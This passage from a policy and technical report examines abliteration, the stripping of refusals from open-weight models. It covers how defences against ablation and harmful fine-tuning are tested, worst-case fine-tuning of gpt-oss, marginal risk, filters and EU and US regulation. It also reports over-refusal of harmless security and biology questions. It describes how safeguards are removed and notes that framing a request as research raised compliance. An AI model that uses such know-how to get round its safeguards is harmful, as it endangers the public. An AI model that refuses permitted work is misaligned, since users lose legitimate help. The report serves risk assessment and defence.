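There is less evidence about how much defences hinder people who adapt the model for legitimate purposes. Brugere and colleagues list how eight earlier defences were evaluated, and only the entry for Booster includes accuracy on a new fine-tuning task. A vaccine laboratory that fine-tunes a filtered model, for example, would have to supply the missing biology itself, and the filtering would make that biology harder for the model to learn. INSEP could also make false refusals harder to correct, because methods such as the false-refusal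 vector of Wang and colleagues rely on differences between mean activations. Evaluations of defences meant for adaptable models should therefore measure how many examples a defended model needs to learn a harmless new task, compared with the original.

### Why authors' own results look stronger

Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, the best defence lasted only several hundred steps in tests by other researchers.

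Results for ReFAT differ widely between studies. In the original study, it cut harmful replies after ablation by at least three quarters. When Brugere and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with it, the harm score after ablation was 0.73, against 0.80 for the undefended model. On the combined score, ReFAT did worse than no defence for five of the eight models.

This can happen even when authors are honest, because they usually test a defence against the modification it was built to resist. Every earlier defence against abliteration in the list by Brugere and colleagues had been tested against at most one abliteration method. Authors also have more reason to spend weeks improving the defence than the attack. If they adjust the defence until it passes their test, the final score partly reflects that adjustment.

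Outside tests can make a safeguard look weaker than it is. A method may do badly because the testers used default settings on a model it had never been tuned for. Testers may also have their own defence to promote, as Brugere and colleagues did. The most convincing result would come from testers with no competing defence who let the original developers check the setup. Few such tests exist. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no tampering evaluation.

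### A fair test

The tester should write down the claim being tested and the budget before starting, and try the same modifications on the undefended model to check that they work. The modifications should include at least one weight edit, one change to the activations, and fine-tuning on both harmful and harmless data. They should also include some that the defence's developers did not consider.

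The test should include some harmful topics that appear in neither the defence's training data nor the prompts used to choose the modifications. It also needs prompts in several languages.

Repeated runs have to vary both the training of the defence and the modification. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times and ran three of the weight edits three times on each trained copy, giving nine results per edit for each defence. One defence had an average combined score of 0.42 on Qwen2.5 7B with a standard error of 0.20, so a study that trained it only once could have reached a very different conclusion. A developer releasing a single finished model needs to repeat only the modifications.

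A test on this scale is practical for a small model. Suppose the tester tries four modifications 40 times each on both the defended and undefended models, for a total of 320 runs. The tester then needs new prompts to repeat the most damaging version of each modification three times on each of three copies of the defended model, which adds 36 runs. At an assumed one hour per run, the whole test takes 356 hours on one graphics card.

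The report should give the average and worst results, along with false refusals, coherence and general ability. An average can hide a modification that removes the safeguard completely, and someone determined to misuse the model would look for that modification. A supportable claim might read, "In 40 tries with each of four modifications, using up to 5,000 training examples, no version that kept 90% of its knowledge score gave harmful help on more than 10% of 400 requests." The claim should include a date, because a later method could change the result.

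## Deciding on the release, hosting and use of modified models

People who have a model's weights can remove most of the safeguards inside it, so safety depends heavily on who gets the weights and what safeguards surround the model when it is used. A developer who has modified a model can keep it private, run it as a service or publish the new weights. The developer can reverse either of the first two choices, but can't recall published weights that other people have downloaded.

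### Availability and harm

Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. The developer of one abliteration tool claimed that, by his own count, people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had 13 million downloads, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation. The download figure can include many downloads by the same person.

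In September 2026, a Californian start-up began offering hosted access to an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese open-weight model. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes how the company advertises the model for security work that other models refuse. Customers don't need the skill to edit a model or the hardware to run one.

There is much less evidence that modified models cause harm than that they are available. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended an abliteration tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. The first case is an unverified claim, and the second shows interest but not what happened afterwards. Developers receive no logs from models run on private computers, so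 the lack of documented cases is also weak evidence that the models are safe.

Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, cites more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. The count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation he directs. It is evidence that violent people use AI, but it doesn't measure how much harm came from removing refusals, because it covers AI tools in general, including ordinary chatbots, and an attacker might have managed without AI.

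### The arguments over access

The main argument in favour of owners is that people who run a model on their own machines for lawful purposes should be able to decide what it discusses. They can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. The tool's developer told NPR that he finds it intellectually stifling for a very small group of companies to decide what is acceptable. He also fears that if only powerful organisations have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Access also matters for research, since Arditi and colleagues could not have tested the refusal direction without removing it.

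Security teams have to reproduce attacks to defend against them, so a model that refuses halfway through a test is of little use to them. Gizmodo reports that many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 complained about refusals of harmless questions on cybersecurity and biology. Police could also use a modified model to simulate terrorist plans. According to SC Media's September 2026 report on the hosted service, some security companies value abliterated models for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

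The case against easy access is that terrorists could benefit from it. Hadley agrees with sceptics that terrorists favour cheap, simple and adaptable technology, but he thinks an abliterated model fits that description almost perfectly. Its users need no account, leave no record with a provider and have no terms of service to break. He expects harm from encouragement as well as information, because a long conversation can gradually settle someone's doubts about violence. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that some abliterated models cheerfully praised a plan for a bomb.

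Hadley considers open models among the most valuable developments in the field. He and the tool's developer disagree largely about how many people a refusal stops. Someone whose request is refused may give up, rephrase it, search the web or switch to another model. Removing refusals does the most harm if many dangerous people would otherwise have given up.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would happen anyway:

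marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

The second term has to include the alternatives people already have. Suppose a novice can complete 10 of 100 harmful tasks with a search engine, 25 with the best existing abliterated model and 28 with a new one. The new model adds 3 tasks for someone who already uses the existing model, and 18 for someone who previously had only a search engine.

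The example shows that a release can affect capability and access differently. A second abliterated copy of the same model adds almost no capability, but a website that runs it may still bring it to people who could never have installed it. Hadley similarly notes that few individuals can run very large models at home, but that this barrier disappears once a company offers one as a service.

His organisation tried to measure what AI adds to web search. It sent harmful requests to 27 models, gathered what a competent person could find online for the same requests, and graded the difference. About a third of nearly 2,500 replies gave meaningful help beyond the search results. Fifteen models gave at least one such reply about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Each model gave roughly 90 replies and needed only one of this kind to be counted, so the figure of fifteen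 is a poor guide to how often a model would help.

The two models in the test whose refusal behaviour had been removed, by abliteration or otherwise, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. But full refusals made up only 57% of replies across all 27 models, and describing a request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Much of the help was therefore available without any change to the weights. The test used single requests with no follow-up, so persistent users could probably have got more help from the unmodified models, in which case removing refusals would make less difference.

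### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI considered marginal risk when deciding whether to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considered whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create a known threat.

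Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) answered these questions in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by modifying a model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a similar model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing and others to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They did not release any of these versions.

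The first version refused almost no unsafe prompts and could keep its general abilities. One biology test shows why developers need such a version. The released model scored zero on detailed questions about biological threats because it refused them, while the version trained for biology scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The biology-trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

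Cybersecurity training had little effect. The original model had never refused the test tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues then compared these results with those of other models. OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below "High", scored better than the biology version on three of four internal tests and one point worse on the other. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1. On most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored close to the unmodified gpt-oss. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High", and the company released gpt-oss.

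The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm. They also used small datasets and simple tools, so they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. SecureBio's results are a useful partial check because OpenAI was judging its own product.

Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If each of ten releases adds 3 points to the best open model's score, no single release looks important, but together they add 30. They therefore propose setting a limit on absolute risk as well.

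### Open models in 2026

The comparison with o3 is weak evidence about the open models released since. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares two newer ones with earlier closed models. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months before. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025, the gap between open and closed models was 6 to 10 months.

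The attack simulation gives weaker evidence than the short tasks, because AISI used few simulated networks, none with active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The tests covered only cybersecurity, so they can't show how far behind open models are in biology.

The open models are cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The lower price helps attackers most when they can retry without anyone noticing, for example when searching published code for flaws.

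British and American government institutes later jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2. Hadley reports that it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Refusals hardly affected any of these results. Kimi K3 helped with offensive tasks without objection, and DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused but complied after a few repeated attempts. In cybersecurity, therefore, publishing the weights of a capable model may add far more risk than abliterating it afterwards. Security teams may also need abliterated models less often than the sellers of those models suggest. Neither conclusion applies to subjects where the original model refuses reliably.

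### What each party can still control

| Party | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Worst-case tests, staged release, licence terms or no release | Advice and new versions, but no recall |
| Hosting platform | Rules for uploads | Removal of its own copies, warnings and checks on who downloads |
| Company that runs the model for others | Choice of models to offer | Filters, customer checks, logs and closure of accounts |
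| Deployer | Tests of the model and its licence | Filters, user accounts and records of changes |

A staged release lets a developer offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the joint government assessment appeared on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The interval is useful only if it is long enough for testing and the developer is willing to delay publication when the results are bad.

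Hadley wants developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. If they succeed with a highly capable model, he suggests a controlled release or none. He knows of no major open release that included such a test, although Wallace and colleagues came close by training gpt-oss not to refuse. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* also calls for independent risk tests, but pairs them with a commitment to regular releases. In return, American companies would get legal protection to cooperate on security.

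Platforms can restrict what they host, but they have to define what the restriction covers. The International AI Safety Report, which WXXI News cites, mentions limits on models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Such a rule might not cover an abliterated model, which has no such specific purpose. GitHub bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that could help someone develop malware, because that code is useful for education and security. A platform that bans abliterated models can remove its own listings, but not copies elsewhere. The tool's developer is already preparing for such removals.

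A company that runs a model has more control than a site that only distributes it. It can limit use, close accounts and, if its privacy terms allow, read requests. Gizmodo reports that the September service says it blocks text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. SC Media reports that customers can add their own moderation rules, but that the service had no robust identity checks at launch. Hadley argues that companies that run models should investigate customers who use stripped models on a large scale.

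### Filters outside the model

Filters can still work after abliteration because they don't depend on the model's own refusals. An input filter checks the request before the model reads it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user does. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful exchanges, and their mistakes are independent, the share that passes both is

m₁ × m₂.

If the input filter misses 20% of harmful requests and the output filter misses 30% of harmful responses, 6% get through both, assuming the misses are independent. But the same unusual wording may fool both filters, and the share could then be as high as 20%. Developers therefore have to test the filters together. Results also vary with the kind of request, as Llama Guard 3's did in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

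Filters can bring back the false refusals that a developer has removed. The health service in the earlier example receives 9,950 ordinary requests and 50 harmful ones a month. A filter that catches 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the ordinary ones would stop 40 harmful requests and about 100 ordinary ones, so roughly seven in ten blocks would be mistakes. A general-purpose filter could do worse on questions about drug doses. The final acceptance test should therefore cover the whole service, including its filters.

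Identity checks let a hospital limit a less restricted model to staff accounts and investigate misuse. But on a public service, they may drive away people with embarrassing medical questions, so separate models for staff and the public may be better.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping documentation and having a copyright policy. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the most capable models. The guidelines give an indicative test:

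compute used for the modification > one third of the original training compute.

If the modifier can't find or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so ordinary full fine-tuning meets the test only if it uses at least about a third as much data as the original training. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, that threshold is about 5 trillion. Fine-tuning once on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 2.5 million tokens, or one two-millionth of the threshold. Abliteration involves no such training and also falls far below the threshold.

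The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning and minor modifications fall below the compute threshold. The legal position of an abliterated model with systemic risk is less certain. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, describes the compute figure as a rule of thumb and significant change as the core test. Removing refusals uses very little compute but could significantly change the risk. The guidelines are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

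A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess the risk and reduce it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Uploading a model to a repository doesn't make the repository its provider. Separate rules may apply to anyone who builds a modified model into a product, even if the modification is tiny.

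### Licence terms

The Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not models with systemic risk. A model qualifies only if its licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely. The licence can't ban commercial use or require a new licence above a certain number of users, but the Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions on especially dangerous uses, and identity checks that don't unfairly discriminate by country.

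A developer who publishes a modified model has to check what the original licence requires, such as crediting the first developer or releasing the new model under comparable terms. A breach can lead to legal action against a company with a known address, but that threat does little to deter an anonymous user with a private copy.

### US rules and proposals

US federal policy is mostly voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order for government testing of advanced models before release. The order creates no licensing requirement, and binding rules would have to come from Congress, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the resulting framework covers only closed models and places no restrictions on open models after release. In August, officials told companies they were considering whether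 to include open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

Members of the House of Representatives saw abliterated models demonstrated in April 2026, and one of them, Andy Ogles, called their availability frightening. The main proposals since then concern large developers:

- A House bill from June would require audits of four leading AI companies and suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports.
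- A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- A draft from Anthropic would cover only developers of very large models with high AI revenue or research spending. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that it would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

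The House bill's audits and Anthropic's draft would therefore not cover an individual who edits a downloaded model. A power to block releases could affect companies that publish new open models, but could not withdraw weights that people already have.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects new bills on frontier models, but says that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) points out that states may act sooner. A company that offers a modified model in several states therefore has to keep track of each state's law.

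### Whether the health service should publish its adapter

Suppose the health service's adapter passes its tests, and another clinic asks for a copy. Publishing it would probably add little risk if fully abliterated versions of the same model are already available. But people who downloaded it would get it without the filters, staff accounts and system prompt that were part of the tested service. Sharing it privately, along with those settings, would meet the clinic's need and let the developer send corrections later.

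In either case, the developer should record the exact original model, the type of modification, the source and amount of training data, the compute used and the test results before and after. The record should also include the licence and a fingerprint of the files. The compute figure is needed to compare the adapter with the EU threshold.
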